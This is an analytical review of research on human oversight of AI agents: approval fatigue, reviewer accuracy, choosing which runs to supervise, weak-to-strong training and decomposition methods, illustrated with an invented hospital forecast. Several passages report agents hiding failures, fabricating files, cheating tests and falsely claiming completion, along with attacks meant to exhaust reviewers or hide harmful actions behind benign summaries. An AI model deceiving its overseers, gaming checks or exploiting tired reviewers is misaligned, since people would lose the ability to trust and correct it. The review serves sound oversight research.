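Many agents ask a person before they take certain actions, and the reviewer has to notice which requests deserve thought. If an agent didn't ask when it should have, a reviewer reading the trajectory afterwards has to notice the missing request, which is probably harder.

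The best-known problem is approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic, two companies that build agents, each describe it as a core vulnerability. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval more often could therefore make a system less safe. It gives the example of a reviewer who reads five requests carefully but, after three hundred harmless ones, approves a dangerous one without checking it closely.

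Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent takes 1,000 actions and ten of them need a person's judgement. One harness sends a reviewer 20 actions, including eight of the ten, and the reviewer, who is still alert, handles 90% of those eight correctly, or about seven. Another harness sends all 1,000, and the reviewer, now tired, handles three of the ten correctly. The second harness would do better only if the tired reviewer handled more than 72% of the ten correctly. Whether it is safer to ask less therefore depends on how fast reviewers' attention falls as they review more actions, which has to be measured on real reviewers.

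Approval rates are a poor measure of how well people judge an agent's work. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Anthropic's data on deployed agents suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Some may have shifted their attention from individual requests to the overall direction of the work, while others may have stopped reading the requests. A better test would be to plant choices that clearly need approval and count how many people stop at them, much as Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects in code. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest planting known errors to catch reviewers whose attention has slipped.

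Attention alone might not have saved the hospital forecast, since even a wide-awake reviewer might approve a deletion that looks so routine.

### Which causes the evidence supports

The most obvious explanation for poor judgements is the amount of material, but the evidence on people is indirect. Annotators in Qi and colleagues' study agreed less on the longer runs, but these were coding runs and the shorter ones were customer-service conversations, so the type of task may explain the difference. For models, Deshpande and colleagues found a correlation of −0.38 between the length of a log and accuracy in locating its errors. All six methods that Zhang and colleagues tested did worse on longer trajectories than on the shortest group. However, accuracy didn't consistently fall as more steps followed the root cause, so the root cause's distance from the end doesn't reliably predict how hard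 it is to find. To isolate the effect of volume, researchers would have to show people the same run with and without its irrelevant steps.

We have firmer evidence that the information a reviewer needs is scattered. Hu and colleagues traced 619 failures by desktop agents and found that 78.1% of the errors became visible three or more steps after the root cause, with a median of 17 steps. In Qi and colleagues' coding runs, 73% of critical errors contradicted the task instructions, which may be a hundred steps away from the mistake. In their customer-service runs, 46% contradicted something earlier in the trajectory. A reviewer can see such an error only by keeping two distant passages in mind. However, these figures don't measure how many more mistakes people make as a result.

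Lack of expertise also seems to matter. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If these results hold up, knowing the subject helps a reviewer more than knowing the tool, and the hospital would do better to ask someone who understands discharge records than someone who is experienced with agents.

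Mitchell and colleagues make the fullest case that fatigue and over-reliance weaken oversight. They start with Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", which argued that operators of automated systems lose practice and awareness of the situation, and so are least prepared to step in when the machine fails. They also cite research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and on complacency after long periods of reliable operation. They conclude that overseeing agents wears down the abilities people need to oversee them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar decline, in which repeated requests make review reflexive and reviewers eventually lose the knowledge they need to review.

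This is a position paper, and much of the research behind it concerns other kinds of automation. It seems reasonable to expect the same weaknesses in people who supervise agents, but the strength of those weaknesses over a day of reading trajectories is still inferred. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment offers some support. In 12 preliminary interviews, people described checking less once an agent had done well a few times. In the main study, participants seemed to over-rely on checks they knew to be limited, accepting faulty code with high confidence after it passed them.

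Fatigue doesn't seem to explain the missed defects, because participants found more silent defects in the second half of the session than in the first. Six tasks may be too few to tire anyone. The experiment directly varied one possible cause, whether a warning appeared, and participants readily found the faults that came with a warning. But the warning described the problem, and participants couldn't move on until the checks passed, so we can't infer much from this about how they would respond to a vague alarm somewhere in a 150-step log.

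### When the output itself misleads

An agent's own account of its work can add to the reviewer's difficulties. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training on human feedback could make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them. The study is now two years old and tested single answers, not trajectories.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a more recent study of "agentic upward deception", in which agents that ran into obstacles concealed their failures from the user. Some gave unsupported results, some quietly replaced a source they couldn't reach, and some fabricated files. The study shows that agents can produce misleading reports, but not how often reviewers believe them. The confident errors in Dissanayake and colleagues' study give reason for concern. An outsider could also exploit tired reviewers. The *Singapore Consensus*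 cites researchers at Google DeepMind who anticipate attacks designed to wear people down with requests or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless summary.

Mitchell and colleagues worry that such problems could reinforce themselves, though they present this as a possibility. A tired reviewer might approve a plan because the explanation reads well. The developer treats the approval as a sign of success and trains on it. The next model writes smoother explanations and simpler plans that are easier to skim, so people scrutinise them even less. This can happen without anyone intending it if what people approve differs from what is correct and training rewards approval.

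### What experts might do differently

Most of the agreement figures for root causes come from people who already knew the run had failed. A hospital manager reading the bed forecast isn't told whether the run failed. Someone who knows there is a fault will keep looking until they find one, so these studies can't show how often a reviewer would suspect a fault without being told.

Samples that contain only failures also can't show how often reviewers object to good work. Suppose 10 of 100 runs are faulty, and a reviewer catches 80% of them but also wrongly rejects 20% of the good ones. The reviewer then rejects 26 runs, 18 of which were good. A study of failed runs could estimate the 80% catch rate but not the 20% false rejection rate, which produces most of the rejections in this example.

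The students' results also don't show how well specialists would do. Expertise probably helps, since an experienced engineer might know which steps in a coding run are routine and reach the cause sooner. But it probably doesn't make the task easy. The professionals in Pisupati and colleagues' study took 20 to 30 minutes even with the suspicious steps already marked, and the advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment left about 43% of silent defects in place.

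Better agreement among experts would not prove that they were right. Experts who share a habit such as dropping incomplete records will all make the same systematic error. To detect it, a study needs an independent way to establish the correct answer, which for the hospital would mean tracking down the 800 patients. *Looks Fine to Me* used seeded defects, and Hu and colleagues computed reference values for every stage of their desktop tasks.

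## Whether the hardest cases are the most valuable to supervise

People miss many of the faults in long trajectories and often disagree about where those faults began. An overseer with little expert time might spend it on these trajectories because correct verdicts on them are scarce and mistakes in them could have serious consequences. The value of doing so depends on what makes a trajectory hard and how often the experts would judge it correctly.

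### What "hard" can mean

A case can be hard to perform, be hard to judge or have serious consequences, and it often has some of these properties without the others. An equation may take an agent hours to solve, yet a reviewer can check the answer in a minute by substituting it back. Deleting 800 hospital records takes one line of code, but judging the deletion requires some knowledge of who the patients were. A payment to the wrong account is easy to make and to recognise, but it can still ruin a small company.

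Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success (*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, 2026). Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they can't explain how. The researchers use "hard to supervise" only for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

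Difficulty also depends on who faces the task. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used published results to rank questions from six test sets by how difficult they were for thousands of language models. Most correlations between this ranking and human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, expert rating and length, were weak or absent. If the same holds for agents, choosing "hard" trajectories by the agent's failure rate will produce a different set from choosing them by how much reviewers disagree.

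### The premises of the argument

The argument for concentrating supervision on the hardest runs has four premises: errors are more likely in them, training does not remove the errors that reviewers miss, errors in these runs cause larger losses, and easy runs teach an agent little that is new.

Agents are more likely to make errors on work that is hard to perform, almost by definition. They also seem to misreport more when a task is beyond them. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own documents, which report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. But a task can be hard to judge without being one the agent tends to fail, and the premise that errors are more likely applies much less to those tasks.

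The premise about training is less obvious. Suppose an agent produces 100 faulty reports. Fifty contain errors that reviewers catch 90% of the time, such as a total that doesn't add up, and the other fifty contain errors that they catch 10% of the time, such as a biased deletion. Reviewers catch half of the faulty reports overall. Training discourages the faults they catch, so assume, as a crude simplification, that those disappear and the rest stay. That leaves 5 reports with conspicuous errors and 45 with subtle ones, and the same reviewers catch 9 of these 50, or 18%. After another round of training, they catch 11% of what remains.

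The agent has improved, because half its faults are gone. But the reviewers' catch rate has fallen by almost two-thirds, even though they are as careful as before. The calculation also rests on the optimistic assumption that training adds no new errors. If dropping incomplete records makes a report look tidier and reviewers reward tidiness, training will lead the agent to drop more of them.

Bowkis and colleagues make this argument about AI agents that do safety research, based on reasoning rather than an experiment. They add that an agent's mistakes may not resemble the human mistakes that reviewers know to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that the file is meant to test for deception. In many fields, later results expose such errors, as experiments eventually did with the luminiferous aether, the medium through which physicists once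 thought light travelled. But these corrections can come too late, as the hospital's would.

It is much less clear that hard cases carry larger losses. A competition maths problem may be extremely hard even when a wrong answer has no consequences. Linked decisions tend to raise the stakes, but the size of the loss depends on what follows from a step, not on how hard the step is. If the 800 dropped stays had been ordinary ones, deleting them would have been harmless but just as hard to judge.

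The premise that easy cases teach little is about training, and there are experiments on it. Those experiments come after an explanation of how the other quantities combine.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a run contains a serious error, d the chance that a review finds and corrects it, L the loss this avoids, and c the cost of the review in the same units as L. Then:

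value = p × d × L − c

The following numbers are invented.

| Case | p | d | L | c | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine run | 0.02 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| Hard run, review often works | 0.3 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Hard run, review rarely works | 0.3 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | −0.35 |

If reviewers correct 40% of errors, reviewing the hard run is worth almost 90 times as much as reviewing the routine one. People fixed roughly that share of silent defects in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment. If reviewers correct only 5%, reviewing the hard run costs more than it saves, even though the run is just as dangerous. The review breaks even when d, the share of errors corrected, equals c / (p × L), which is about 17% here.

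An overseer with a fixed budget should require a higher d before reviewing a hard run. One hard review costs as much as 50 routine ones, which together are worth 0.4, and the hard review is worth that much only if d is at least 30%. If d is between 17% and 30%, reviewing the hard run is better than doing nothing, but spending the same money on routine runs would do more good, provided there are enough of them.

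Optimisation pressure can move a case from one side of this line to the other. In the example of the 100 faulty reports, the catch rate fell from 50% to 18% while the number of faults halved. If the same changes apply to the hard run, p drops from 0.3 to 0.15 and the value of a review falls from 1.0 to −0.23. Each run still has an expected loss of 1.5, but reviewing in the old way is no longer a good response to it.

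The model leaves out at least two things. Reviewers also reject good work, which causes delay and rework. And a verdict used for training also affects later runs, so a correct one can be worth far more than the formula implies, while a wrong one can do harm beyond the wasted review because it rewards the error.

In the model, a tool that raised d from 0.05 to 0.4 on the hard run would add 1.05 per run, more than twice the cost of the review. This is a reason to develop better ways to review the hardest cases, even where reviewing them today isn't worth the cost.

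### How much information a verdict carries

Accuracy matters more than it might seem. If half of all runs are good, and a reviewer is right with probability a on good and bad runs alike, one yes-or-no verdict carries this much information, in bits:

information = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a)

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time supplies 0.531 bits per verdict, and one who is right 60% of the time supplies 0.029, so one verdict from the first carries as much information as about 18 from the second. With a simple majority vote, it takes about 40 independent reviewers at 60% to match one at 90%, because the vote ignores the margin.

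The same reasoning applies to hard and routine runs once we account for how likely the overseer already thinks a fault is. If only 2% of routine runs are faulty, a 90%-accurate verdict on one provides about 0.05 bits, because the run was almost certainly fine. For a hard run with a 30% chance of a fault, a 90%-accurate verdict provides 0.46 bits, roughly nine times as much. If accuracy on the hard run is only 60%, the verdict provides about 0.02 bits, half as much as the verdict on the routine run.

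All of this assumes that reviewers err independently. Suppose instead that 80% of analysts regard dropping incomplete records as good practice and would approve the hospital agent's deletion. A single reviewer has a 20% chance of reaching the right verdict, and a majority of eleven has about a 1% chance. Adding reviews makes the wrong verdict look more certain because most reviewers share the same error.

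### Which tasks teach an agent most

In training experiments, models can learn very little from easy tasks. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, asked which tenth of a set of questions a developer should pay to use. They had each model attempt every question five or ten times, ranked the questions by success rate, and trained separate copies of the model on the hardest 10%, the easiest 10%, a middle 10% and a random 10%. The table gives the change in test accuracy in percentage points.

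| Task and model | Easiest | Middle | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| School maths, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| School maths, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Tracking objects, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | −1.6 | 13.6 |
| Tracking objects, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| Tracking objects, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

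Training on the hardest questions produced the largest gains every time, though a random sample sometimes came close. The gap between the hardest and easiest questions also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B, which started out weaker at school maths, gained 40.3 points from the hardest questions and 36.5 from the easiest, presumably because it could still learn from the "easy" ones. Pikus and colleagues also report that only the hardest subset improved results on a much harder competition, but that test had 15 questions, so the improvement from 33.3% to 40.0% is one more correct answer.

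The explanation lies in how the training works. The researchers used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which, like the calculation for the hospital agent's four attempts, compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group. If every attempt succeeds, each reward equals the average, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. The same happens if every attempt fails. When a model solves a task with probability q and makes G attempts, the chance that the group contains both successes and failures is:

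1 − q^G − (1 − q)^G

With eight attempts, the chance of mixed results is 99% for a task the model solves half the time, 57% for one it solves 10% of the time, 8% for one it solves 1% of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves. Pikus and colleagues found that 34% of training steps on the hardest school maths questions had mixed results for Qwen3-4B, compared with 4% on the easiest. So "hardest" here means questions that the model usually fails but sometimes gets right. Their experiment didn't isolate questions the model never solves, but under this training method the model can't learn from those until it starts solving them or the feedback distinguishes between failures.

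That conclusion changes if the reward comes from a fallible reviewer. Suppose the agent never succeeds at a task, but the reviewer mistakenly approves one failed attempt in ten. In 57% of groups of eight attempts, at least one failure will get a reward, and the weights will no longer be zero. Every positive weight will then go to an attempt that fooled the reviewer, so a task that would teach the agent nothing under perfect grading will train it to produce convincing failures.

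The experiment varied how hard the questions were to answer, but all were equally easy to judge because the answers were known in advance and a program graded them correctly. Its result supports supervising hard questions when someone can supply correct answers, but it doesn't show whether supervising them is worthwhile when the verdicts are likely to be wrong.

Other work also finds that training only on easy tasks works poorly, but its results on training only on the hardest tasks are mixed. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) trained five models, each on a different level of difficulty, and found that those trained on the two hardest levels did best on a balanced test. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied a different method, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher's feedback on the student's own attempts. Models trained only on grade-school problems, or only on extremely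 hard ones, generally did worse than models trained on a varied mixture.

### What linked decisions add to training

Most of these experiments use questions with a single answer. *Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looks at trajectories in which later decisions depend on earlier ones. In one example, a shop customer asks to exchange a bottle and a lamp, then confirms only the lamp. The shop's software would still accept an exchange of both, so a check that each action ran without error would miss the mistake. Finding it requires comparing the exchange with the customer's last message.

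Such links are rare in ordinary training data. Among 34,772 candidate trajectories, 40.9% contained at most two decisions suitable for training, and only 10.0% contained a usable decision after a genuine error. The researchers therefore built tasks around sequences of decisions that the data lacked, such as a failed lookup followed by a question to the user and a second attempt. They trained only on actions that the agent could justify from what it had seen at the time. They kept failed actions in the record so that the recovery made sense, but didn't train the model to imitate them.

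Models of five sizes improved their average score on three tool-use tests by 16.9 to 29.8 points, with the biggest gains on multi-turn tasks. On one set of simple single-turn requests, four of the five got worse by 6 to 13 points. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to gather information when one immediate action would do.

These gains come from the whole recipe, not just the choice of examples. A more relevant comparison for that choice fixed the budget at 14,819 trajectories, with equal amounts of training text. Selecting trajectories for variety covered 942 more kinds of linked sequence than selecting at random, and the average score was 70.6% rather than 68.2%. This is suggestive at best, because each figure is from a single run and one task in the smallest test moves the average by 0.56 points. The average fell from 72.3% to 69.4% when the target rose from two examples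 of each sequence to four, even though the amount of training data grew.

This is some evidence that agents learn things from linked decisions that they don't learn from isolated ones. It is stronger evidence for the value of variety than of difficulty, because the researchers selected sequences the data lacked, not the ones agents found hardest. Automatic checks did all the judging, so the results don't show how valuable human supervision of such runs would be.

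### Training on easier cases instead

If people can't judge the hardest runs, developers could train on runs that people can judge and hope that what the model learns carries over to the hardest ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalisation, and if it works well enough, the hardest cases need much less supervision than the argument assumes.

The early results were encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared models on hard questions after training on easy questions, on hard questions or on none. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data the easy data delivered:

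supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

On science, maths and general-knowledge questions, Hase and colleagues found that training a model on easy questions usually gave between 70% and 100% of the improvement on hard questions that training on hard ones gave. For example, if a model scores 50% with no training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, the easy data has given 80% of the improvement. When they assumed that hard questions cost twice as much to label, spending the money on easy ones gave better results on the hard test more often than not. Easy data also gave better results on college and high-school science when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

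The recovery shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. With one simple method, training on questions for 13- to 14-year-olds recovered 74% of the gap on college questions, while training on questions for 8- to 9-year-olds recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues think that the easy examples mostly prompt a model to use knowledge it already has. They also note that they could test only questions with reliable answers, so the results may not extend to problems that no amount of human effort can label.

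Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tried something closer to oversight. Reasoning that checking a solution is easier than producing one, they trained process reward models on the three easier levels of a set of competition maths problems. They then used the models' scores to choose among many candidate solutions to problems from the two hardest levels. This worked well, and the advantage was larger on the harder problems.

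Using the scores as a training signal helped less on hard problems. In one comparison, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on easy problems from 28.2% to 45.4%, but on hard problems only from 12.2% to 14.9%. Training on easy questions alone had already raised hard accuracy to 14.1%, so adding hard questions and step scores gained another 0.8 points, or about two problems in the test. The best version, with supervision restricted to easy problems, reached 34.0% overall, slightly above an earlier model trained on every level.

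Later work gives more reason for doubt. Kordi and colleagues split each of their six question sets into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Models improved most on levels close to the one they had trained on. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than before training. This happened in both directions, so training on the hardest questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

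There are two reasons not to treat this as a refutation. First, Kordi and colleagues ranked questions by how hard models find them, which is sensible for studying how models learn. Overseers need easy-to-hard generalisation because people can't label the hard cases, so human difficulty, which Hase and colleagues mostly used, is the more relevant measure for them. Second, Kordi and colleagues trained models only to imitate correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on smaller planning problems improved results on larger ones with every method tested except plain imitation, and generally most with GRPO.

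None of these studies tests whether a model that learns to judge short runs can then judge long ones with linked decisions. *Trajectory2Gym* provides some discouraging evidence about performing long runs, though not about judging them. One model from another team scored 77.6% on tests that mostly involve choosing and calling the right tool, close to the 78.6% scored by the researchers' own model. But it trailed by 47.5 points on customer-service tasks where each decision depends on earlier ones. The two models had different training data, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that skill at single steps may not carry over to whole runs.

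Bowkis and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. Checking whether training on an easier task has carried over to a harder one requires evaluating performance on the harder one, but the approach is meant for tasks that nobody can evaluate. They see two possible solutions, either a theory good enough to predict what carries over or a better way to judge the hard task. Even a few trustworthy verdicts on hard runs would be very valuable for testing whether training had carried over, even if there were far too few to train on.

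### Training a strong model on weak labels

Weak-to-strong training keeps the hard cases even though their labels will often be wrong. Burns and colleagues introduced the approach at OpenAI in 2023. They trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one and found that the strong model could become more accurate than the labels it learned from, as described in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024). The usual measure of this improvement is performance gap recovered. For example, if the weak model is 60% accurate and the strong model would be 80% accurate with perfect labels, a strong model that reaches 75% with weak labels has recovered 75% of the gap.

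This can work when the strong model can already answer most of the questions correctly and the mistakes in the labels are effectively noise. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more worrying. A model trained on verdicts about the hospital's forecasts would fit those verdicts best by learning that analysts approve of dropping incomplete records. If it learned which deletions distort a forecast, its answers would conflict with its labels. A capable model could learn either. A weak model standing in for the human reviewer may not make the kind of error that real reviewers share.

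AI agents now do some of this research themselves. Bowkis and colleagues cite work at Anthropic by Wen and colleagues (2026) in which agents optimised the performance-gap score. This is a sensible first task for automated researchers because a program can compute the score wherever the correct answers are known. But the score measures success only on questions that someone could already mark. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents eventually to design such measures as well as optimise them, and a flaw in a measure could then affect all the research that relies on it.

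### Many cheap labels or a few long reviews

An overseer may be able to get more accurate labels by paying more for each. Mallen and Belrose studied this trade-off on yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks. They priced a correct label at one notional dollar and a label from a small, error-prone model at ten cents. They trained a larger model on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones, and looked for the best way to divide each budget between the two.

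| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a very small budget, it is best to buy many cheap labels, because a handful of correct labels isn't enough to train on. With a medium budget, a mixture is best. At $257, cheap labels made up 90% of the labels in the mixture but took only about half the money. With a large budget, it is best to buy only correct labels.

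Mallen and Belrose also tested a version of the claim that hard cases are the most valuable to label. After training on the cheap labels, they bought correct ones only for the questions about which the model was least certain. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, which is within the variation between runs. It made no difference at the other budgets. Uncertainty measures how hard a question is for the model, so this is weak evidence that picking the hard questions helps little, at least on short tasks where every correct label costs the same.

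As models become more capable, the quality of labels may matter more relative to their number. On a test of academic knowledge, a few hundred correct labels got most of the available accuracy from a 70-billion-parameter model, but not reliably from an 8-billion-parameter one, and GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with as few as ten examples. This would matter if the main constraint on oversight is how much human time a developer can spend on each action, as Shlegeris (2024) argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*. He thinks people could understand most of what near-future AI systems do if they spent long enough on it. If large models learn from fewer examples, the best plan might be to collect many fewer labels and spend far more on each.

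This is an opinion without data, but the information formula shows how strong the case could be. Suppose an expert is right 60% of the time after half an hour with a trajectory and 90% of the time after five hours. A hundred hours is enough for either 200 short reviews, which give 5.8 bits in total, or 20 long ones, which give 10.6. Each long review gives about 18 times as much information as a short one, so long reviews are the better use of time unless they take more than about 18 times as long. In the hospital example, five hours might be enough to phone the wards and ask what happened to a sample of the 800 patients.

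That example depends on the improvement from 60% to 90%, which is an invented figure. In the studies of agreement on root causes, people spent about half an hour on each trajectory, and none of the studies measured how much another four hours would have helped. Shlegeris himself calls for research on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources devoted to it. Extra time probably helps most when the evidence exists but is scattered. It would help much less if the expert never thought to question the deletion.

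Twenty verdicts also cover only 20 situations, so an agent might learn to trace missing discharge dates and still mishandle duplicate records. Long reviews cause delays too. Shlegeris notes that slow verdicts make training less effective when the agent keeps changing in the meantime, and that a deployed agent may have to wait for its reviewer to finish.

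## Splitting a trajectory into questions people can answer

An expert who can't judge a whole trajectory in half an hour may still be able to judge a small part of it. Decomposition splits a judgement into smaller questions, gets separate answers and combines them. A model can also learn to predict the combined judgement, and reviewers can then use it to help answer larger questions.

### Iterated amplification

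Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this idea into a training method called iterated amplification. It works as a loop:

1. A reviewer takes a question, such as whether the hospital's bed forecast is sound, and writes a smaller question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the model answers the smaller question. The reviewer can then ask another, which may depend on the first answer.
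3. After a set number of these questions, the reviewer combines the answers into a verdict.
4. The model trains to give that verdict when it sees only the original question.
5. The reviewer starts again with the improved model, which can now help with slightly harder questions.

At first the model answers at random and can't help the reviewer, so it learns to answer only the questions a person can answer unaided. Once it can answer those, the reviewer can split harder questions into smaller ones and combine the model's answers, and the model learns to answer the harder questions next. To save the reviewer's time, a second model learns to write the smaller questions and combine the answers, and it produces most of the training data. The finished model answers a question directly, without splitting it, and may reach its answer differently from the reviewer.

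Reviewers can use this method even when nobody knows the right answer, because the model learns what counts as a good answer entirely from how the reviewer splits questions and combines answers. But a reviewer who never asks about the missing patients will train a model that ignores them too.

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial problems. In one, the model had to find an item's position after many repeats of the same shuffle of 64 items. To find its position after 32 shuffles, you can ask for its position after 16, then ask where another 16 would take an item that starts there. On all five problems, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification took 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split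 a question and combine the answers.

However, the "reviewer" in these experiments was a hand-written program, and each problem had a known way to split it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real tasks.

### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a closely related method called recursive reward modelling. A person first trains a simple agent with a reward model based on their judgements of its results. That agent then helps the person judge the results of a more capable agent, which helps them judge the next.

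Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take too long, so other agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the person can use the same method to train the agents that do them. At the hospital, a helper might list every record the forecasting agent removed and describe the patients, and the reviewer would then decide whether the forecast is still sound.

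Leike and colleagues describe their method as iterated amplification with reward modelling in place of imitation. In the amplification experiments, the model imitated answers that the reviewer and copies of the model had put together, so each round could teach it only what that team could produce. With recursive reward modelling, the agent can find a solution that no one on the team would have thought of, as long as the person can recognise, with help, that it is good. The method therefore depends on evaluation being easier than production, which Leike and colleagues state as an assumption. This assumption can fail even for short pieces of work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, many participants accepted code with silent defects that was only a few lines long.

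### The book-summary experiment

The best-known test with real people is *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of about 600 tokens. The model summarised every passage, then groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on, level by level, until one summary covered the whole book. It also saw earlier summaries from the same level, so that each new one would follow on from the last.

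People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received. At the top of the tree, that text was a handful of lower-level summaries, so someone could judge a summary of a whole novel without reading the novel. Reading and summarising a whole book took more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of these smaller tasks. In the time people spent on about 100,000 judgements and written examples, they could have read and summarised at most 2,000 books.

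For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data, and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. These scores overlap with those of human-written summaries, but the model's average was much lower. Readers complained that the model confused characters and often missed the point of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out his presidency.

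Summaries of whole books scored significantly lower than summaries at any single stage, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors that built up from one level of the tree to the next. A reviewer who checks each summary only against the summaries below it can approve every stage while the final result becomes less faithful to the book. Wu and colleagues think it might have helped to let people consult the original text when the lower summaries were confusing, but they didn't try this, partly because their models could read only about 2,000 tokens at once.

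Feedback from higher up the tree also helped surprisingly little. A model trained on only the first group of passages in each book and the summary that combined them did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. The last and most heavily trained full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. One possible reason is that people agreed less about which summary was better when the lower-level summaries they worked from were less coherent. But Wu and colleagues couldn't rule out a software bug or chance, so this is weak evidence against supervising the harder levels.

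### Who chooses the questions

A reviewer might split the question of whether the hospital needs 500 beds as follows.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Was the cleaning code correct? | Yes, it removed the records without a discharge date, as the agent intended |
| Is 5 days the right average for the saved file? | Yes |
| Does the hospital expect 100 admissions a day? | Yes |
| Is 100 × 5 equal to 500? | Yes |
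| Does the cleaned sample represent all patients? | No, it leaves out 800 long stays |

The first four questions follow the agent's steps, and someone who asked only those would approve the forecast. The fifth is about a link between steps, namely whether the file from session 1 was suitable for the average in session 2.

The fifth question can be split further into three: how many records did the agent remove, why did they have no discharge date, and how long did those patients stay? A date may be missing because the patient hadn't left when the hospital exported the data, which is more likely during a long stay. A records clerk could look into this without knowing anything about bed forecasts. Decomposition therefore makes the fault much easier to confirm, but only after somebody has thought to ask about the removed records.

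Leike and colleagues say that the split has to be exhaustive, because an agent may do anything with an aspect of the work that nobody assesses. They suggest having one agent propose the questions and another look for omissions. That could work well, but only if the two agents have different blind spots.

Several recent projects check the split as well as the answers. Under the annotation guidelines in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which covers computer-using agents, people judge whether the division into subgoals is correct and usable, separately from judging each step. A second person does the same work blind before the two compare their judgements. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains agents that can hand parts of a task to copies of themselves. Its model judge fails a subtask if the agent split it up in a useless way, even if the final answer is right.

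*ASTRA* (2026) scores sets of sub-questions on four qualities, including whether they are sufficient to solve the original task, and averages the scores. Averaging may be reasonable for generating training data, which is ASTRA's purpose, but it would be a poor rule for oversight. A set that failed completely on sufficiency could still score 75% by getting full marks on the other three qualities.

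*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) goes further and trains one model to split a task, carry out the parts and grade them. The model must set the grading criteria for each part before it sees any of the work, so it can't adjust them to suit the result. Training also rewards it for writing criteria that agree with verified outcomes. This is a sensible safeguard against lenient grading, but criteria set in advance can still omit the missing patients, and the hospital has no verified outcome to compare them with.

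### The cost of a question tree

If a reviewer splits a question into five parts, then splits each part the same way, four rounds of splitting produce 625 final questions. Answering them at two minutes each would take about 21 hours for a single trajectory. Someone also has to combine the answers for each of the 156 questions higher in the tree.

Suppose each final answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and one wrong answer is enough to overturn the conclusion. The chance of at least one error is:

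1 − 0.99⁶²⁵ ≈ 99.8%

On average, about six answers will be wrong. If three people answer every question and the majority decides, the chance of an error somewhere in the tree falls to about 17%. With five people it falls to 0.6%, but they have to give 3,125 answers in total. These improvements depend on people making different mistakes. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance for each question that everybody gets it wrong, the chance of an error somewhere in the tree will stay near 46% no matter how many people vote.

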